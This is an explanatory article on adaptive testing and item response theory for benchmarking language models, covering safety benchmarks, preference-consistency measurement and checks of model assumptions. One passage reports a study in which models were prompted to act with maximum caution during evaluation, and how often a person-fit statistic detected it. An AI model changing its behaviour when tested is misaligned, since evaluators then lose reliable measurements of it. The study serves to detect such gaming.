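An adaptive test needs items that researchers have already calibrated. Each item's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) then stay fixed while the test estimates the ability (θ) of one new model. A system called ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, works like this:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
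2. Update the ability estimate. ATLAS averages over all the abilities the model might have, weighted by a bell curve and by how well each ability fits the answers so far.
3. Calculate how much information each remaining item would give at the current estimate, and ask one of the top five at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold, such as 0.1. The test asks at least 30 items and at most 500.

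The random pick in step 3 prevents the test from relying on the same few items for every model.

For example, if the test uses the Rasch formula and takes the most probable ability as its estimate, a pass on an item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.40. The next item should then have a difficulty of about 0.4. A pass on that item raises the estimate to 0.74, and a fail lowers it to 0.07.

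### Why the rule favors items with a 50% pass rate

Step 3 uses Fisher information, which measures how much we can expect one answer to narrow an estimate. To derive it, take the log-likelihood of a single answer y, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

ℓ = y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

Under the two-parameter formula, P = σ(a(θ − b)), and P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P). The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

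dℓ/dθ = [y/P − (1 − y)/(1 − P)] × aP(1 − P) = a(y − P)

At the true ability this slope averages zero, because y equals P on average. Fisher information is the variance of the slope. A pass/fail answer has a variance of P(1 − P), so

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.10 when P is 88% and 0.02 when P is 98%. If a model is almost certain to pass, a pass adds little to what we know, and a fail would add a lot but rarely happens.

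The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives at most 0.25, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 400 such items. An item with a discrimination of 3 gives up to 2.25, so as few as 45 can be enough. A very short test therefore needs very discriminating items to estimate ability precisely.

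Highly discriminating items are informative only over a narrow range of ability. If a model's ability is 2 units above an item's difficulty, an item with a = 3 gives 0.02 units of information and an item with a = 1 gives 0.10. Early in a test, when the ability estimate is still rough, the item that appears most informative can therefore be a poor choice.

### Results on benchmarks

The best-known test of this approach is Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. They compared adaptive tests with random questions, which they scored either by accuracy or by IRT. To see whether a short test measured a broader ability, they used it to predict each model's rank on a second benchmark of the same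 ability. They also measured how much the scores fluctuated from one saved stage of training to the next. Lower is better for both measures:

| Method | Error in rank, 10 items | Error in rank, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

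With 500 items, nearly all of the small improvement in predicted ranks comes from IRT scoring, and all of the reduction in fluctuation comes from adaptive selection. With ten items, IRT scoring and adaptive selection each improve predicted ranks and reduce fluctuation.

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, while an adaptive test contained 0.01. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test at a fixed precision instead of a fixed length, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway. They point out that the method works less well for a model that is stronger than the whole calibration cohort. Such a model quickly reaches the items that no earlier model solved, and the calibration can't estimate the relative difficulty of those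 items.

ATLAS used more than 3,000 models, 90% of them for calibration. Its adaptive test stopped when the standard error reached 0.1, which took an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. But if the standard error had really been 0.1, the average difference should have been about 0.08, so the test probably stopped too early. On TruthfulQA, the average difference was 0.064, so the stated precision was about right.

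Item values also carried over fairly well to new models. On ARC, the science benchmark, the average error was 0.084 for a random group of held-out models, 0.091 for a model family left out of the calibration, and 0.126 for models released later.

### Safety benchmarks and graded scores

The ten-item safety tests from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked well on the benchmarks HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The researchers calibrated the items on 75% of their models and tested the rest, over 20 random splits. Ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the reduction shrank to 4% to 21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

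*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and measured how well short tests reproduced the full ranking of ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones. This is compatible with the findings of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who measured the error in the score and used a larger cohort.

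On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. Random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after more than 3,000. Random questions did equally well with IRT scoring and with plain safety scores, so the problem was how the algorithm selected questions. SafetyBench has 11,435 items, but the researchers had only 19 models for calibration after setting aside ten for testing. With so few models, many of the items that seem most discriminating probably do so by chance.

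Many consistency measures are graded, such as the share of repeated runs in which a model passes. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1. They replace P with the expected score μ and use

I ≈ a²μ(1 − μ)

where a is now the same for every item and reflects how noisy the scores are. The test also stops differently. It keeps questioning two neighboring models in the ranking until it is 95% confident which is better, or until the budget runs out.

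The researchers used 21 models and nine combinations of task and scoring method, such as summarization scored by word overlap. Each time, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four. With about 2% of the items, the adaptive test's rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75 with the rankings from all items, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a fixed set of highly discriminating items. The adaptive test and the fixed set each did best on four of the nine combinations.

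The fixed set was less reliable on unfamiliar models. It ranked three models from families outside the calibration perfectly in five cases, but in roughly reverse order on both TruthfulQA measures. The adaptive test averaged 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set. However, Balkır and colleagues estimate that calibration saves more resources than it uses only after about 70 model evaluations, which is more than most consistency studies would run.

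### An agent in production

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested these methods on a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. One full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. They had 574 runs from 52 days of development, and used the first half to calibrate the questions and the second half to test each method. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

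| Questions asked | Random | Fixed set across all difficulties | Adaptive, one trait | Adaptive, several traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With only 50 questions, the one-trait adaptive test was off by 6.46 points, worse than random questions (4.41) and the fixed set (3.28). One likely reason is that the algorithm picks questions from a narrow range of difficulty, and these may require different skills from the rest of the benchmark. The several-trait version can choose questions about abilities it hasn't yet tested, and it was more accurate than random selection at every test length.

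She and Lin nevertheless adopted the fixed set. It is simpler to run, its questions can run in parallel, and every version of the agent answers the same ones. It also worked without recalibration on five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points at 200 questions.

Position habits, misreading and near-ties can each cause a model to fail a consistency test, so a one-trait adaptive test that asks only a few questions could easily do worse than one that chooses questions at random. If researchers plan to test only a few dozen models, a fixed set of questions that covers a range of difficulties is probably the better starting point.

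### Why near-ties don't measure precision

Adaptive testing needs a small change even for ordinary consistency items, because a model can pass many of them by chance. With a floor on the pass rate, the general formula for Fisher information is

I = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1 − P)]

Item information is highest at a pass rate of 81% for swapped pairs, which have a floor of 50%, and at 91% for triads, which have a floor of 75%. An algorithm that aimed for a pass rate of 50% would pick items on which the model does no better than chance.

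The individual choices behind these items need a larger change. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a model picks the option it values more with probability P = σ(λd), where λ is its choice precision and d is the utility gap. The derivation above works in the same way, with λ or d in the place of a:

information about the gap = λ²P(1 − P)
information about precision = d²P(1 − P)

An answer gives the most information about d when d is zero and P is 50%, but it gives none about λ at that point. A model that values two options equally picks each one half the time however precise it is, so collecting more answers would not help estimate λ.

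To find the best gap for measuring precision, write x = λd. The information about λ is then x²P(1 − P)/λ², which is largest where

x(2P − 1) = 2

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where the model picks its preferred option about 92% of the time. The table shows how the two kinds of information change, as a share of their maximum:

| x = λ × gap | Picks preferred option | Information about the gap | Information about precision |
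|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 64% |

Even at the best gap, each choice gives little information. The maximum of x²P(1 − P) is 0.439, so after n choices

standard error of λ, as a share of λ ≈ 1/√(0.439n)

Estimating λ with a standard error of 10% takes about 230 choices, even if the researchers know the utilities exactly. The model would pick the less valued option in only about 19 of them, and the estimate depends on those few answers. Better question selection can't reduce the number of choices needed, because 0.439 is already the most information one choice can give.

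A rough comparison needs far fewer choices. If one model is twice as precise as another, about 38 choices from each would make the difference twice its standard error.

### A two-stage design

The two kinds of information could be collected in two stages, first with near-ties to locate a model's utilities and then with more lopsided choices to measure its precision. No published study appears to have done this with language models, so the design below is only one possibility. Choices alone determine only the product of precision and utility, so the example uses money as the unit and assumes every dollar is worth the same.

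Suppose a model values a car at about $3,000 and has a choice precision of 1.2 per $1,000. In the first stage, the test offers the car or an amount of cash. It raises the amount when the model picks the car and lowers it when the model picks the cash, until the model is about equally likely to pick either. Fifty choices near that amount would give an estimate of the car's value with a standard error of about $240.

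In the second stage, the best offers are $2,000 from the tie, because 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The test offers a choice between $1,000 and the car about 115 times, and between $5,000 and the car another 115 times. Using offers on both sides of the tie reduces the effect of errors from the first stage. If the first stage's estimate of the tie is off by $240, offers on only one side would make the estimate of λ wrong by about 12%. With offers on both sides, the errors mostly cancel, and the estimate is wrong by less than 2%.

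The designer doesn't know λ in advance, but a rough guess is enough. Any offer for which the model picks its preferred option between 82% and 97% of the time gives at least three quarters of the maximum information. The test could begin with 20 choices on each side of the tie, then move the offers closer to it if the model never picks the less valued option, or further away if it often does.

The same offers can also serve both purposes. Under D-optimality, a standard criterion, the best compromise is to place them where the model picks its preferred option 82% of the time. Each choice then gives 58% of the maximum information about the tie and 79% of the maximum about precision.

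Misreading is a bigger problem in the second stage than in the first. Suppose the model misreads 5% of questions and guesses the answers. On near-ties this makes no difference, because the answers are already close to 50/50. On lopsided offers, it lowers the choice rate from 92% to 90%, which makes the estimate of λ about 10% too low. The test therefore also needs some extremely lopsided questions to measure how often the model misreads.

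Even without a common unit such as money, the design could compare a model with itself under different prompts. If a new prompt leaves the model's utilities unchanged but doubles the log-odds of its choices, the prompt has doubled the model's precision.

### Choosing pairs among many options

Near-ties are harder to find when a test covers hundreds of outcomes. To find them, Mazeika and colleagues use an adaptive algorithm that favors pairs with similar estimated utilities and options the model has rarely compared. They report that this estimates utilities more accurately than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. This suits their purpose, but it concentrates the test on the choices that are least useful for measuring precision.

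*Just Sort It!* (2015) uses a simpler method, repeatedly sorting the options with an ordinary sorting algorithm that takes the noisy choices as its comparisons. Sorting n options takes about n log n comparisons, while random pairs require a number that grows with n². For 500 options, one sort would take roughly 4,500 comparisons out of 124,750 possible pairs. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) instead calculates which comparison should narrow the whole set of estimates the most. In tests on image and video quality, its method gave the most accurate scale of those compared, particularly when there were many measurements.

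*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* optimizes its questions in advance. It drew portfolio pairs from a grid of 170 portfolios, removed pairs in which one portfolio was better in every respect, and used D-optimality to select from the remaining pairs. It gave the open models 680 pairs and the frontier models 400, each in both orders. The selection depends on differences in return and risk, not on how likely a particular model is to pick either portfolio. That is reasonable for the open models, whose log-odds the researchers could read directly. For the frontier models, they had only sampled choices, and a pair for which a precise model almost always picks the same portfolio would reveal little about that model.

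### Precedents in human testing

The closest precedent is Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), by the economists Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer. DOSE starts with a formula for preferences and a probability for each possible set of parameter values. It selects the question that should give the most information about the parameters, updates the probabilities from the answer, and repeats. Their 2018 paper, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used DOSE to estimate how strongly individual people dislike losses.

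*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that DOSE estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods in simulations. In a survey of 2,000 Americans with real money at stake, DOSE estimates of risk and time preferences were more stable over time and took less time to collect. They also showed a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability, which measurement error had partly hidden.

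DOSE doesn't need separate stages. If choice precision is one of the unknown parameters, the same criterion will tend to select comparisons between options of nearly equal utility while the utilities are uncertain, and comparisons with larger utility differences once they are known. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) includes a test problem of this kind, which uses comparisons between baskets of goods to learn both a consumer's preferences and how sensitive the answers are to differences in utility. The utility formula makes a basket with ten of every good worth exactly 10, which fixes the unit.

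Both methods rely on the formula from the first question onward, so if it is wrong, the algorithm may keep asking questions that can't reveal the mistake. A two-stage test is less efficient but easier to check. For example, if the model is much more reliable at $2,000 below the tie than at $2,000 above it, a dollar isn't worth the same at every price, and the designer can change the formula.

### Repeated and deterministic answers

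Measuring precision requires asking a model the same question many times, each time in a fresh context. If all 230 questions came in a single conversation, the model might repeat its first answer to be consistent, and the estimate of λ would be far too high. The test should also keep the temperature fixed and present the two options in each order equally often, and the fit should include a separate term for position.

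Some models give the same answer every time. If a model picks the better option in all 230 runs, the best estimate of λ is infinite, but the data still give a lower limit. We can be 95% confident that the slip rate is below about 1.3%, so the log-odds of picking the better option are at least 4.3. The test should then move the offer closer to the tie.

At temperature zero, comparing options closer in value may not help, because the model may always pick the car against any amount up to $3,000 and always pick the cash against anything higher. The designer can still reword the question and see how far the switching point moves. If the switching points for different wordings follow a logistic distribution with scale s, the choice rates averaged over wordings follow the Bradley–Terry rule with λ = 1/s. But this λ measures sensitivity to wording, not the randomness of repeated answers, so researchers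 shouldn't compare it with another model's λ from repeated runs.

### Why violation rates from adaptive tests aren't comparable

An adaptive test makes questions harder for models that do well, so raw scores become almost meaningless. Under the Rasch formula, every model ends up passing about half of its items. The same thing happens to inconsistencies in a preference test. Suppose that one model is ten times as precise as another and that a test gives each of them its own best offers for measuring precision:

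| | Less precise model | More precise model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice precision (λ), per $1,000 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Distance of the adaptive offers from the tie | $2,000 | $200 |
| Two answers to an adaptive offer disagree | 15% | 15% |
| Two answers to an offer $500 from the tie disagree | 46% | 0.5% |

The two models look equally inconsistent on the adaptive offers but enormously different on the common offer. Adaptive spacing also hides differences in how often models produce cycles. If a test spaces three options so that neighbors have x = 2.4, any model that follows the Bradley–Terry rule will produce a cycle 1.4% of the time.

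Studies should therefore report the estimated precision, or use it to predict how often each model would contradict itself on one fixed set of questions. She and Lin do something similar with pass rates, combining the answers to the questions they asked with the predicted chance of passing each question they did not ask. Mazeika and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting cycles on randomly drawn triples.

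Predictions can be wrong if the formula behind them is wrong, so the safest design would also give every model the same small random set of questions. If a model contradicts itself on those questions much more often than predicted from its estimated utilities and precision, the adaptive estimate has missed some of the model's inconsistency.

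## Testing the assumptions on model data

An ability estimate supports the claim that one model is more consistent than another only if three assumptions hold. Differences between models must come from one trait, answers to different items must be unrelated once that trait is accounted for, and each item must be equally hard for equally able models. Researchers have tested these assumptions on language models' benchmark results and found violations of all three. No one appears to have tested them on preference-consistency items, so the benchmark findings are the best available guide to how they could fail there.

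### One trait or several

A test can measure a single trait and still contain both easy and hard items. Under the Rasch and two-parameter formulas, however, the abler of two models has the better chance on every item. Suppose that model X passes 95% of items that swap the options and 70% of items that reword the question, while model Y passes 75% and 90%. No pair of abilities fits these figures. Which model looks more consistent depends on how many items of each kind the designer included:

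| Share of swap items in the test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 87% |

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for this problem in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that includes four sets of harmful requests. The average pass rate is 92% to 94% on three of the sets, so only HarmBench, at 67%, still separates the models well. They used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model passed an item only if two judge models both gave its answer full marks.

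The researchers hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted several formulas to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden answers. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. Lower is better. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical probability (a geometric mean):

| Formula | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
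|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, two-parameter with a floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two unnamed traits, two-parameter | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three named traits, Rasch | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three named traits, two-parameter | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven named traits, two-parameter | 0.255 | 77% |

The three named traits correspond to direct, scenario and copyright requests, and the seven to subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. With unnamed traits, every item can depend on every trait, and how much it does is estimated from the data.

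The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the evidence against a single trait. The two-parameter formula includes the Rasch formula as a special case, so its best fit to the training answers is at least as good. But the reported AIC values imply a training log-likelihood of about −12,000 for the two-parameter formula and −8,100 for Rasch, so the fitting program, py-irt, evidently missed a much better solution. A fairer comparison uses the Rasch formula throughout, and moving from one trait to three then lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The three-trait, two-parameter version also beat the best one-trait formula in all five random splits of the data.

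Most of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.79 with ability on scenario requests, but ability on copyright requests correlates at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, and much less on its willingness to refuse. When they removed the copyright items, adding a second trait lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Using one score for both direct and scenario requests would therefore lose little information.

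Hiding random answers also somewhat overstates the benefit of adding traits. When a formula predicts one OpenAI model's hidden answer, it has usually been fitted to other OpenAI models' answers to the same item. A second trait can improve the predictions just by capturing habits that one developer's models share. Hiding all of a developer's models would be a stricter test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common traits across their eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate ability on each benchmark for 134 models and checked how many underlying factors could account for the correlations between these abilities. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They interpret the three as follows:

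- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark called AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end because it rewards answering harmless requests.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65). The researchers regard only "at least two" factors as well established. They also fitted the traits directly to 5,055 items and predicted the answers of held-out models. The log-loss per answer, calculated from their totals, was 0.416 with one trait, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four, so most of the improvement came from adding the second trait.

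Their results also show that benchmark scores can cancel each other out when combined. Abilities measured by HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively, because a model that refuses nearly everything does well on the first and badly on the second. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96.

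Consistency items could conflict in the same way. For example, a model that always picks the first option fails items that swap the options but passes items that both swap the options and negate the question. If models differ mainly in how strong this habit is, scores on the two kinds of item will correlate negatively, and their average will be a poor measure of any model's consistency. Reversing one of the scores wouldn't help, because the combined score would then measure the habit.

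Naming a trait correctly requires evidence from outside the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found four main factors in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. GPT-5 read the 100 items most closely tied to each factor and proposed a description, which the researchers revised. They checked the descriptions against two other benchmarks, one in graduate-level science and one in olympiad mathematics. The factor they called formal, multi-step modeling correlated more strongly with both than the two factors for recall and conceptual understanding did. A trait labeled "preference consistency" would need similar support, such as evidence that it predicts how stable a model's choices are in ordinary use.

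### Whether consistency is a stable trait in people

Economists have been treating consistency as a personal characteristic for longer, with discouraging results. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), participants divided money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. Each participant did the task in three formats (a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles) in each of two rounds, so the researchers could compare consistency scores across formats and rounds.

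Nitsch and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the usual standard, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. These are the results for 148 people who made 40 choices in each format and round:

| Index | Same format, two rounds | Different formats, same round |
|---|---|---|
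| Afriat index | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Houtman–Maks index | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

An earlier experiment with 53 people and 20 choices gave even lower agreement between formats for the Afriat index, 0.07 in one round and 0.36 in the other. The researchers also reanalyzed five published data sets on risk, food and other choices, where the index's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.50.

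If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two formats with a correlation of 0.4 will rank two randomly chosen people in the same order of consistency 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Unreliable scores also hide links with other characteristics, as the DOSE survey showed for risk aversion and cognitive ability.

The tasks were hard enough by economists' usual check, since more than 99.9% of simulated random choosers in the larger experiment violated GARP. A test can therefore distinguish people from random choosers very well and still distinguish poorly between people. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the poor separation mainly to small differences in consistency between people, rather than to especially noisy measurements.

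This matters for language models because reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. Suppose random error on the Afriat index has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the test-takers' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.03, reliability is 0.5. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, the same test has a reliability of 0.9. A group of models ranging from very weak to very strong could easily produce high reliability, but the test might still be useless for ranking the five best models, which probably resemble each other more than people do.

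A designer of consistency tests should therefore include several kinds of item, such as swaps, rewordings, triads and budget choices, and compare a one-trait fit with one that gives each kind its own trait. The designer would hold out each model family in turn, calibrate the items on the other families, estimate the held-out models' traits from half of their answers, and predict the other half. Repeating the whole test with new options would show whether the ranking lasts, and the designer should report this separately for strong models. A small cohort may not settle whether one trait is enough. With 30 independent models, an estimated correlation of 0.8 between two traits is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. If the question remains unsettled, it is safer to call one model more consistent than another only if it leads on every kind of item.

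### Answers that share a cause

Language models can violate local independence even when they answer every item in a fresh context with no memory of the others. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) explain why in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Two items are dependent if, among equally able models, passing one makes passing the other more likely. This happens when the items share a passage, paraphrase each other or reward the same trick.

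Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair formal proofs. In one of the proof-writing tasks, the problems come in families with the same hidden structure, so a model that knows the trick for one problem tends to solve others in the family. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore fitted separate IRT models to different families in this task. The results support this choice, because the order of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 depends on the family. GPT-5.1 has the higher estimated ability on Tseitin formulas, which encode contradictions about odd and even numbers on a network, while Grok 4 has the higher estimate on pigeonhole problems, which need a counting argument. These estimates are rough, because each family has only a few dozen problems and the cohort had 24 models.

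When models only had to check proofs, difficulty depended much less on the problem family and more on the length of the proofs and formulas. The same problems can therefore violate local independence badly in one task and hardly at all in another.

The most direct harm is false precision. Suppose that a consistency test has 100 items in 20 groups of five, and that passes within a group still correlate at 0.3 once we allow for ability. By the formula for clustered samples, the test contains about as much information as 45 independent items:

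100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45

The true standard error is then about 1.5 times the one the IRT software reports. If one model leads another by two reported standard errors, it leads by only 1.35 true standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Like position habits, dependent items can skew the ability estimate towards whatever they share, such as one badly worded option in a preference test. If 30 of the 100 items include an ambiguous description of a medical treatment, models that misread it will get low consistency scores even if their other choices agree perfectly.

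The usual check is whether the residuals of different items are correlated across models. A residual is a model's actual result on an item minus its predicted chance of passing, x − P. If ability explains everything that two items have in common, their residuals should be nearly uncorrelated. With 30 models, though, residual correlations have a standard deviation of almost 0.2 by chance alone. A test of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so around 250 would have correlations beyond ±0.37 even if no items were dependent. It is better to decide in advance which pairs might be dependent and average their residual correlations.

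### Response habits on the map

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that can find shared causes nobody thought of in advance. It places every model and every item at a point on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch log-odds:

log-odds of passing = θ − b − distance

Suppose two models have the same ability and θ − b is 1.5 for an item. If one model is at a distance of 0.5 from the item and the other is at a distance of 2, the first passes 73% of the time and the second 38%. Items that the same models pass more often than ability and difficulty predict end up close together.

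The researchers fitted the map to 1,348 models' results on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In several tasks, items with the same correct answer clustered together. In one task, the model must decide whether a person who follows a set of directions returns to the starting point. The 145 "No" items were in one area of the map and the 105 "Yes" items were in another.

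The raw results for a task called Web of Lies make the reason plain:

| Model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

Neither BgGPT nor Hebrew-Gemma shows any sign of telling true from false, but both score about 50%, so ordinary IRT would give them middling abilities on this task.

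The same thing turned up in an older test of deduction. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzed a task from bABI, a set of simple reasoning questions. In this task, models work out which animal someone is afraid of. The items formed three groups. One contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items, and the third contained nearly all the "wolf" items. Scores on the task therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

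Luo and colleagues then added terms for how well each model does on items with a given correct answer, and left these terms out when calculating abilities. The median model moved 61 places in the ranking, and some moved much further. A small Phi model and a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Leaving out the answer terms moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

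Another of their experiments gives reason for caution about the adjusted ranking. They tested 17 models on questions with lettered options and compared the ranking with the one they got by scoring the text of the options without any letters. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, but the correlation dropped to 0.88 when the researchers removed the letter effects statistically. A model may do better on items with a certain answer letter partly because of a habit and partly because those items suit its skills, and the adjustment removes both effects.

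Correct answers aren't the only shared cause, either. In a separate set of 100 models, the map still improved predictions of hidden answers after Luo and colleagues accounted for the task and the correct answer. Log-loss fell from 0.354 to 0.332, and predictions improved in all ten overlapping samples of hidden answers.

A person-fit statistic checks a single model's results by comparing the probability of its whole pattern of passes and fails with what we would expect at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on models whose prompts told them to behave with maximum caution during an evaluation. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 90% of the runs in which the model used maximum caution only for its weakest category of harm, but only 35% of the runs in which it did so for every request, because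 its results then looked like those of an ordinary cautious model.

Person-fit statistics would not detect BgGPT's habit if the "Yes" and "No" items were equally hard. When a model has a 50% chance of passing each item, every pattern of passes is equally probable, including passing all the items of one kind and none of the other. They would also not detect a habit of picking the first option on a balanced consistency test, where a model with that habit passes half the items and fails the rest. Balancing stops the habit from raising the total, but the model still gets the same score as one that is genuinely consistent half the time.

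Before fitting an item response model to a consistency test, the designer should tag every item with the options and template it uses, and with the habits that would pass it, such as picking the first option or the letter A. If the assumptions hold, residuals should correlate no more strongly between items that share a tag than between items that don't, and each AI model should do about as well on items its habits would pass as on items they would fail. If items that share content turn out to be dependent, the designer can score each group as one graded item, as with triads, or estimate standard errors by resampling whole groups of items.

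### Items that favor one group of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing it. One developer's models doing better overall is not DIF. In HarmBench, models available only through an API or a closed service pass 78% of items, and open models pass 51%. Yet when Stewart and colleagues matched models from the two groups on ability, they found no item that clearly favored either group.

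They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which have similar overall pass rates of 87% and 89%. Their main test, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts the models into three ability bands and compares the two groups' odds of passing an item within each band. For example, if six of the eight OpenAI models in a band pass an item and one of the four Anthropic models does, the odds are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 9. The test combines the bands into a single ratio, which should be near 1 if the item is equally hard for OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar ability.

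As a second test, they fitted a formula with a term for the developer:

log-odds of passing = α + βθ + γG

Here G shows which developer made the model. If γ isn't zero, the item is easier for one developer's models at the same ability.

Testing 398 items would produce about 20 false alarms at the usual 5% level. To avoid this, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables without any DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each, and flagged only items that exceeded 95% of these maximums. They did this with one ability per model and again with separate abilities for each kind of request:

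| How the researchers matched models | Items flagged by odds ratio | Items flagged by developer term |
|---|---|---|
| One overall ability | 13 | 17 |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 1 | 2 |
| Seven abilities, by subject | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags disappear when the matching is more specific, as we would expect if the developers' models differ on a second trait. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic models have the same overall ability, but one group is better at copyright requests and the other at direct ones. Every copyright item will then appear to favor the first group. DIF can therefore result from measuring several traits as if they were one.

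But the more specific matching doesn't show that the developers' models are otherwise alike. Stewart and colleagues point out that matching on an ability estimated from the copyright items alone can hide a real difference between developers on those items. Milder differences also remain after matching on three abilities. Without the strict cutoff, 50 items exceed their own 5% thresholds, while we would expect about 20 to do so by chance.

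The test also relies on few failures. At pass rates of 87% and 89%, the 32 models together fail an average item only about four times, so the test could miss an item that is considerably harder for one group.

DIF can make one of two equally consistent models look more consistent than the other. Suppose that a test has 40 items and that both models have a 50% chance on each. If ten of the items become one logit easier for the first model, for a reason unrelated to consistency, its chance on those ten rises to 73% and its expected score rises from 50% to 56%. Repeated runs would not remove this six-point lead, and enough of them would make it statistically certain.

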